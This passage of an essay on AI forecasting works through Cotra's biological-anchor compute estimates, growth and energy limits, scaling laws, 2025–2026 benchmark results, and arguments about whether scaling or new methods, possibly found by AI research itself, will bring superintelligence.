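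Suppose, for illustration, that a model does 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^13 data points. If each data point takes one subjective second, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If each takes 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, training takes 10^34 FLOP. Cotra considered this time per data point, the horizon length, the largest source of uncertainty in her report and let it vary from one second to 10^9 seconds.

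Her last anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. It uses a horizon of years because evolution selected changes to the genome only through their effects over whole lives. She gave the remaining 10 per cent of the weight to the possibility that all of these anchors are far too low.

| Anchor | What it represents | Estimate | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
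| Brain's rate (Carlsmith) | Running one human-level system | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | not used alone |
| Lifetime, simple product | 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years | 10^24 FLOP | not used alone |
| Lifetime, Cotra's median | The same learning by less efficient machines | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
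| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution (Cotra) | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | The same, with more detailed neurons at the upper end | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP | not applicable |

### How fast the supply is growing

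GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote her report, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26, a 5,000-fold increase in five years, or about 5.5x a year. Using the more exact figure of 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 gives 4.4x a year, so 5x is a fair round number for the trend.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a slower growth rate from John Crox, who in 2025 compared earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data and with AI companies' plans for the next few years. He separated the growth into three factors: how much companies spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how long each training run lasts. Together these give growth of 3.6x a year. Cotra had roughly anticipated the first two, including the large expansion of data centres, but had left out the third. Lengthening runs can't keep raising the total for many years, because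 a developer who trains one model for several years will finish with outdated chips and methods.

OpenAI published a widely cited analysis of computing growth in 2018. Epoch AI later found that the growth rate it estimated was too high, and found evidence that the trend was already breaking down when the analysis came out.

Better algorithms add to this growth. To estimate how much, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra suspected progress would be slower on a task nobody could yet test directly, so she assumed a halving every two to three years, or 1.3x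 to 1.4x a year.

Epoch AI estimates 3.0x a year for recent models, and other estimates are as high as 60x. Part of the difference comes from the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier language models left much more room for improvement. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

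The highest estimates also measure something different, the rate at which the computation needed to match an earlier model's test scores falls. Once one developer has reached a score, others can match it with less computation by training smaller models on a stronger model's answers, or by choosing better data. These estimates help predict how soon a given ability will need little computation, but they don't show that the leading developer gets 60 times as much out of the same computation every year. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would have been equivalent to about 4 × 10^35 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, well beyond Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. For forecasting the frontier, 3x a year is the safer choice, though nobody has measured algorithmic progress directly on the task of building a superintelligence.

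### Working the projection

The number of years until the supply reaches an anchor is the logarithm of the remaining factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growing from 5 × 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP requires a factor of 2 × 10^14, or 14.3 orders of magnitude. At 5x a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, this takes about 20 years. If better algorithms contribute a further 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and the time falls to about 12 years.

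The wait depends heavily on the assumed rates. It is nearly 26 years with Crox's figure of 3.6x for computation alone, and about 14 with his combined rate of 10.7x. Combining 5x with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 60x, shortens it to less than 6 years from the same starting point.

Cotra defined her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so estimates for a 2025 run should count five years of algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, that adjustment multiplies 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 243 and reduces the 12-year wait to about 10 years. The table omits this adjustment and assumes that growth never slows. Its last column gives the energy for a single run at 10^12 FLOP per joule with no algorithmic progress, as a share of the roughly 6.2 × 10^20 joules that the world uses each year from all sources.

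| Requirement | Wait at 5x a year | Wait at 15x a year | World energy use at the present rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP (lifetime, Cotra's median) | 2 years | 1 year | under 10 minutes |
| 10^32 FLOP (short horizon) | 8 years | 5 years | 2 months |
| 3 × 10^34 FLOP (medium horizon) | 11 years | 7 years | about 50 years |
| 10^37 FLOP (long horizon) | 15 years | 9 years | 16,000 years |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution) | 20 years | 12 years | 160 million years |

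### Why the trend cannot run that far

The last row shows that the 20-year projection is impossible without enormous gains in efficiency, because a run of 10^41 FLOP would otherwise need 10^29 joules, more than any plausible number of power stations could supply.

Algorithmic progress helps less than the 12-year figure suggests, because computation still has to grow 5x a year throughout. By the end of the 12 years, the largest run would use about 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP. Without more efficient chips, it would need as much energy as the world uses in 250 years. If chip efficiency doubled every two years (an illustrative rate), it would still need nearly four years' worth.

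Electricity would limit the trend much earlier. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days draws about 58 megawatts. Real data centres need more, because chips rarely work at their full rate and cooling takes power too. The world generates about 3.4 million megawatts of electricity on average. If the computation per run grew 5x a year, a single run would need more than that in about seven years, or nine if chips doubled in efficiency every two years. Developers would have to stop well before then, because other people need electricity, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

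Money sets a limit on a similar timescale. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Starting from her revised 2020 price, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would cost about $130 million in computing time, excluding salaries, failed runs and experiments. If computation grows 5x a year while prices fall at her rate, the cost of the largest run rises 3.8x a year. Cotra expected spending on one run to stop growing at about 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy, by analogy with projects such as the Manhattan Project. For the United States that would be around $300 billion, which the trend reaches in about six years with a run of roughly 6 × 10^30 FLOP. If the trend continued for a few more years, the largest run would cost more than annual world GDP.

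The supply of chips and memory has to grow as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in training. A 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP then takes about 145,000 chips, and after seven more years of 5x annual growth it would take 11 billion, more than one for every person alive. Faster chips would lower the number, but only if memory can supply data as fast as they can process it, so manufacturers have to improve both and produce more of them. Memory must also hold the model. As another illustration, a model with 10^14 parameters might need 16 bytes for each during training, or 1.6 million gigabytes in total. At 100 gigabytes per chip, that would fill 16,000 chips, far fewer than the run already uses. Memory speed and the time chips spend exchanging results are therefore likely to limit training before memory capacity does.

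No law of physics forbids replaying evolution with 10^41 FLOP. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which allows about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule at room temperature. A machine at that limit that erased only one bit per operation could perform 10^41 FLOP with the energy the world uses in about half a year. But nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer within several orders of magnitude of that efficiency, and a company could not attempt the replay with any budget or machine now in prospect. If brute force produces human-level AI in the next few decades, it will almost certainly be because training is vastly more efficient than evolution was.

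### Treating an anchor as a date

The most common mistake with these estimates is to treat an anchor as a date. Getting a date from an anchor also requires a forecast of the supply of computation. That date is when someone could afford the computation, not necessarily when the system would work. Whether more computation yields general ability is a separate empirical question.

Cotra's results depend heavily on the supply of computation. Her model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. The new growth data moved the date by 13 years without adding any evidence about how much computation intelligence requires.

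Most of the error came from one input, the growth rate of effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Over six years, the gap compounds to a factor of almost 700. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had objected that such a complicated model really depended on one or two assumptions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that her forecast was too confident because she had used single values for her growth rates instead of ranges.

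Someone who forecasts a date without giving a growth rate, or gives a growth rate without saying how long it can continue, is probably treating an anchor as a date. Varying each rate within its plausible range also shows how much the date depends on it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He did not trust the anchors, because a brain, natural selection and a training run use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating the others. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, which no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could capture. Many people could build an aeroplane by 1920, for example, though no amount of money would have made it possible in 1900. Since researchers were working hard to find such methods, he expected AI to arrive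 before Cotra's median date.

Earlier forecasts in the same style had failed, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the method. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, he thought Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training. When pressed for his own anchor, he suggested something between evolution and a human childhood, because evolution relies on chance and a child's brain is already an intelligent learner. Using the simple figures above, that range runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. This is too wide to be much use as a forecast, which illustrates his point that biology does not determine how much computation is needed.

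Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied to critics of the method in an essay titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still considered the method useful for showing roughly when AI might become affordable even if researchers found nothing better than scaling up existing methods. Cotra likewise treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper limit. If Yudkowsky is right that new methods will arrive first, AI will come before that limit, which is consistent with its being an upper limit.

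The reply depends on evolution's computation being an upper limit on what AI needs. That limit holds if engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection, if a simple simulated environment is enough, and if evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck. It is also a poor limit on the date, because nobody can supply 10^41 FLOP by following the present trend. It supports the conclusion that a method that works probably needs less computation than this, but not that anyone will find such a method by a given year.

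In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges that Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. The new methods Yudkowsky expected have not appeared, and progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective compute, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky's reasoning for an earlier date has held up well. He argued that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones, and existing methods have improved faster than Cotra predicted. Alexander also thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. The remaining distance is an impression, since nobody will know how much computation the task needed until someone has done it.

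### What passing the lifetime anchor shows

Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022, two and a half times the simple estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human brain over a lifetime. The 2025 training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP used 500 times that estimate. Even if a brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what those runs used.

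They did not exceed Cotra's median of 10^28 FLOP in raw computation. If we count algorithmic progress since 2020 at 3x a year, they were equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, which exceeds her median. Whether developers have passed the lifetime anchor therefore depends on which of her numbers we use and whether we count better algorithms.

PaLM was trained with a lifetime's worth of computation but had nothing like the general ability of an adult, so this was not enough with the methods of 2022. Better learning methods might still match the brain's efficiency and reach that ability with 10^24 FLOP, since a person learns language from far less text than a model does. We also can't infer from PaLM how much more computation current methods need, because they might succeed with ten times as much or never succeed at all.

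The comparison with childhood also leaves out what a child starts with. A newborn's brain has a structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts training with random parameter values in a structure that engineers chose. Some of evolution's computation should arguably count toward the child's total, but nobody knows how much.

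## Checking the estimate against what larger AI systems have achieved

Unlike biological anchors, the history of AI can partly show whether more computation produces general ability, because developers have spent decades running general methods on ever larger machines.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can improve a program only by building in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but when computation becomes much cheaper, a simpler method that can use all of it performs better.

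The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same course about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton names search and learning as the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

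The losing chess researchers said that "brute force" search might have won but was not a general strategy. They were right about that program, which could only play chess, but learning has proved far more general. Still, Sutton's cases are all tasks with a fairly clear score at which computers eventually did well, so they can't show that the same approach will succeed at all intellectual work. People also had to invent the general methods that won. The history supports Moravec against anyone who hopes to build intelligence by hand, but it is consistent with McCarthy's suspicion that some minimum of understanding is necessary. It also doesn't show how much computation would be enough.

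### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws do give figures, though for something much narrower than intelligence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

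L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues predicted an α of about 0.054 from their other measurements, and their direct fit gave 0.050. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds that nearly every study gets about 0.05 with this form of the law.

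With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A loss of 2.4, for example, corresponds to a choice among e^2.4, or about 11, equally likely words. Ten times the compute reduces the loss to 2.14 and the number of words to 8.5. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

The returns are small but predictable. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and accurately predicted its final loss on a body of internal code. That curve had an extra term, because some of what people write is unpredictable and no model can reduce its loss to zero:

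L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

L∞ is the floor, and only the part of the loss above it shrinks as compute grows. If the same model, with a loss of 2.4, has a floor of 1.9 and an α of 0.15 (both illustrative), ten times the compute brings the loss to 2.25 and a million times brings it to 1.96. The formula without a floor gives 1.2 for a million times the compute. Two such formulas can fit the same experiments but give different predictions for larger models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found this pattern in two well-known scaling laws, which have similar slopes between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP but diverge strongly outside that range. The largest runs of 2025 used 50,000 times as much compute as the top of that range.

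Kaplan and colleagues' equations also contradict each other at very large scales. Beyond some point, the formula for compute predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows, because compute-efficient training adds data slowly. A scaling law is fitted to a limited range of experiments, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

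### Why lower loss does not predict a given ability

Loss is an average over every word, so it can hide important changes in what a model can do. For example, very little text depends on multiplying two large numbers correctly, so learning to do it would barely change a model's average loss.

Tasks with many steps complicate the comparison further, because steady improvement at each step can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. Suppose a task takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 0.5 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step it completes about 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it completes 95 per cent.

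Performance on real tasks is even less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes tasks on which larger models do worse, the trend changes direction, or there is no trend. Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). However, the same review reports that loss corresponds to ability among models trained on the same data, even when their size and design differ.

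However, developers rarely keep their data the same. They also put models through further stages after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this post-training can shift task performance substantially with no change in pretraining compute. Forecasting ability from loss requires measuring how the two are related, which nobody can do for an ability that no model has yet shown. Evidence about general ability has to come from testing the systems themselves.

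### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that took different tests. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, show that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. The last 17 points took 13 months, so progress has not stalled. No score on the index marks human-level ability or superintelligence, so it can't show how far models are from either. It also covers only the kinds of work that benchmarks test.

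FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best model scored about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Epoch's corrected version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 per cent and calls it the limit of what the test can measure. The two scores come from slightly different tests, since Epoch had dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. These errors don't explain the gap, because even if the same share of Tier 4 had been impossible to answer, a perfect model would have scored 58 per cent on the original. A more important limit is that every problem comes with an answer to check against, whereas a research mathematician also has to decide which problems are worth attempting.

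METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It finds that the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 on. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

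If the trend continued, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, or 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.8 at the slower one. A model that reached that point would still fail half of its tasks. Most of METR's tasks are also software work that a computer can score, whereas a year-long project usually has vaguer goals, and no one has checked whether the trend holds for such projects.

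### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

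The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts.

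| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The extra points did not come from more computation. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 per cent run about $26,000, and on games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (fragments of text) in the Provider Adapter.

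An earlier experiment shows why memory matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness of the time threw away the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

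Models therefore need to be compared using the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for Sol, used a different harness for each model. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold gain.

The test also provides evidence on whether Astra works by brute force. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, and reports that brute-force approaches still do. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. Astra learned from few trials during play, so if brute force explains its ability, the brute force was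 in its training. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and that it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", meaning a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can.

### Three ways to spend computation

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how computation is divided between pretraining and post-training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning much more effectively, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This produced "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning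 before they answer.

Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. A developer that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. More pretraining still helped. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend line through Meta's Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on it or slightly above. But reinforcement learning improved ability more for each dollar spent.

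Developers can scale up post-training only so far before they have to enlarge the whole compute budget. Epoch cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Epoch therefore expected later models to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

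The biological anchors for training leave out the computation used to run a model after it is trained. A reasoning model can use more computation on a hard question, which improves its answer without changing the model. Astra's score in the Standard harness rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, though each increase in effort added less than the one before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling-off as typical.

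These distinctions affect projections of when enough computation will exist. Those projections follow the largest training runs, whose size is a poor guide to the computation behind the best model. The largest runs have grown about 5x a year, a rate that would give a 56-fold increase over the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch notes that most of the leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform them.

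### Dividing progress between scale and method

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the two. It compares the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It models each score using training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each language model. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

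At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold from the best model of the first period to the best of the last, while methods shared across the field made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50, and models from the same developer could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

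The frontier result is good evidence for brute force, but it depends on when the data end. The best model in the study's last period was GPT-4.5. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which beat it on many tasks with less training compute, so a study that ended in August 2025 would probably have attributed a larger share to method. Mertens and colleagues also estimate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which works better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning.

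*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to examine an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computation each model needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and combining them saved less than the product of their separate savings.

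Two changes explained most of the rest. The first replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which current language models use. The second divided computation better between a larger model and more data. Both save more computation at larger scales. In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Together the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that the study reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

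These figures are uncertain because the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. If they hold, progress does not divide neatly into scale and method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives an example. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A study comparing the two years would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody had changed the algorithm since 2018. Forecasters usually multiply growth in compute by a separate rate of algorithmic progress, and their projections would then be wrong for any period in which compute stopped growing.

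Better data is another part of "method". Byrnes uses the example of nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to running the chips more efficiently and 8 to better data. He describes himself as far from an expert and did not check the split in detail. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives data a large role. Developers now spend billions of dollars on data, much of it on work by human experts. This fits Sutton's lesson poorly, because it puts human knowledge into a system by hand.

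The overall rate is also uncertain. According to Epoch's newsletter, published estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency range from about 1.1x to 300x, including their margins of error. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x, so the 3x used in many forecasts is cautious but uncertain.

Much of the progress at the frontier up to early 2025 came from applying a few general methods at rapidly growing scale, so "brute force" is a fair name for it. The term fits progress since then less well. Reinforcement learning is a general method that uses a lot of computation, but people have to supply tasks that can be scored reliably, and gains from curated data and better harnesses depend little on computation.

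### Whether scaling will be enough

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people who work on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, or reason as if they do. On this view, scaling is mostly enough, with ordinary improvements in method. The record since 2023 fits this view well. It would become doubtful if developers kept multiplying the computation used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning while the capabilities index flattened, or if progress continued only on tasks that a computer can score.

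Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks used in computer vision, thinks language models will not lead to human intelligence, and has called them "not a viable path" (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn how the world works from data such as video, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that the measures that improve with scale do not capture real comprehension. He would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI.

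Marcus was right that loss and comprehension are different, but later models have improved in far more than loss. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 challenges both Marcus's and LeCun's views, because it involved working out the rules of an unfamiliar world and planning with them. LeCun could reply that a small deterministic game is nothing like the physical world, and Marcus that a model which writes its own symbolic notation is moving in the direction he recommended. A stronger test would be an open-ended project that lasts months, with no score supplied and no human correcting the system. Both men would be wrong if a system that is essentially a language model could reliably complete such projects, but their case would be much stronger if systems still couldn't after several more large increases in computation.

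Even then, the wider claim about brute force could still be true. LeCun's alternative is also a learning method, and it may need enormous training runs. If he is right, superintelligence would not arrive until researchers had a better method, which they might then scale up as they did the Transformer.

### A cheaper method that arrives suddenly

Byrnes agrees with LeCun and Marcus that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he draws a much more alarming conclusion. He argued in 2025 that intelligence has a fairly simple core which language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, a sheet of about 100 million similar units that he thinks runs one general learning algorithm. The design for the whole brain has to fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes, and that one design was enough for humans to develop farming, science and spaceflight. Once researchers find the algorithm,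 he expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

That total averages 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s over the 10^9 seconds of Cotra's lifetime anchor. This rate is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, so the figure is possible but optimistic about efficiency. Memory is a harder problem for his guess that a single gaming graphics card would be enough. If each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses needed even one byte, the total would be at least 100,000 gigabytes, thousands of times what such a card holds. His guess can be right only if a computer could do without most of that detail.

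Another objection is that if a much better method existed, someone would already have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that valuable breakthroughs seldom go unnoticed for years, but he points to exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and mathematical proofs that were simple once someone had found them. Several newer network designs have matched the Transformer without clearly beating it. That might mean current methods are close to a general limit, or only that these designs all share the same weakness.

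His most worrying claim is that he expects superintelligence to arrive within zero to two years of the new method first seeming relevant to general intelligence. As support, he estimates that core learning algorithms for language models have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and its proper tuning. If researchers quickly get most of what a new method can give, a powerful method could become superhuman soon after someone makes it work. He does not regard this as strong evidence, and we can't infer much from one case of slow improvement after a breakthrough about how capable the next breakthrough would be at the start.

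If Byrnes is right, the brute-force premise is mostly wrong, because no affordable amount of computation would turn current methods into a superintelligence without a new insight into how learning works. Once someone had that insight, however, nobody would have to wait for new data centres. The largest runs of 2025 used 25,000 times the computation he thinks necessary, so the hardware overhang already exists. By his estimate, tens of thousands of groups could afford the training, so governments could not gain time by watching the largest data centres. He puts the discovery "probably 5 to 25 years" away, and trends in computing or benchmark scores cannot narrow that range or show that the discovery is near.

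His prediction about language models is easier to test than his prediction about what will replace them. He says they will never be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help, whatever training or software developers add. Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games is already some evidence against his view that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. His prediction of a sudden leap would be wrong if a new method appeared but, like language models, took many years and ever larger machines to move from impressive results to superhuman ones. The continued absence of a new method proves little, since he expects it to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds.

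## Estimating how far AI research done by AI shortens the wait

A developer who doesn't know how to build a better learning method might be able to use computing power to find one. Once a model can do an AI researcher's work, the developer can run many copies of it to look for better methods. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips that trained the model can then run a great many copies.

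*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives an example in which those chips can do the work of a million human experts. A company with 1,000 researchers could then replace each of them with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour.

The first such models might be much less efficient. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a model that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The research organisation Forethought published both this paper and Davidson and Houlden's.

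### How the feedback loop works

Better AI researchers could improve chips, but that takes factories and time. They could also improve software, which here means everything except computing power, including algorithms, training data and the programs built around a model. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, counts software as one of three feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own progress. Forethought concentrates on the software loop because it could run on existing hardware.

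Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

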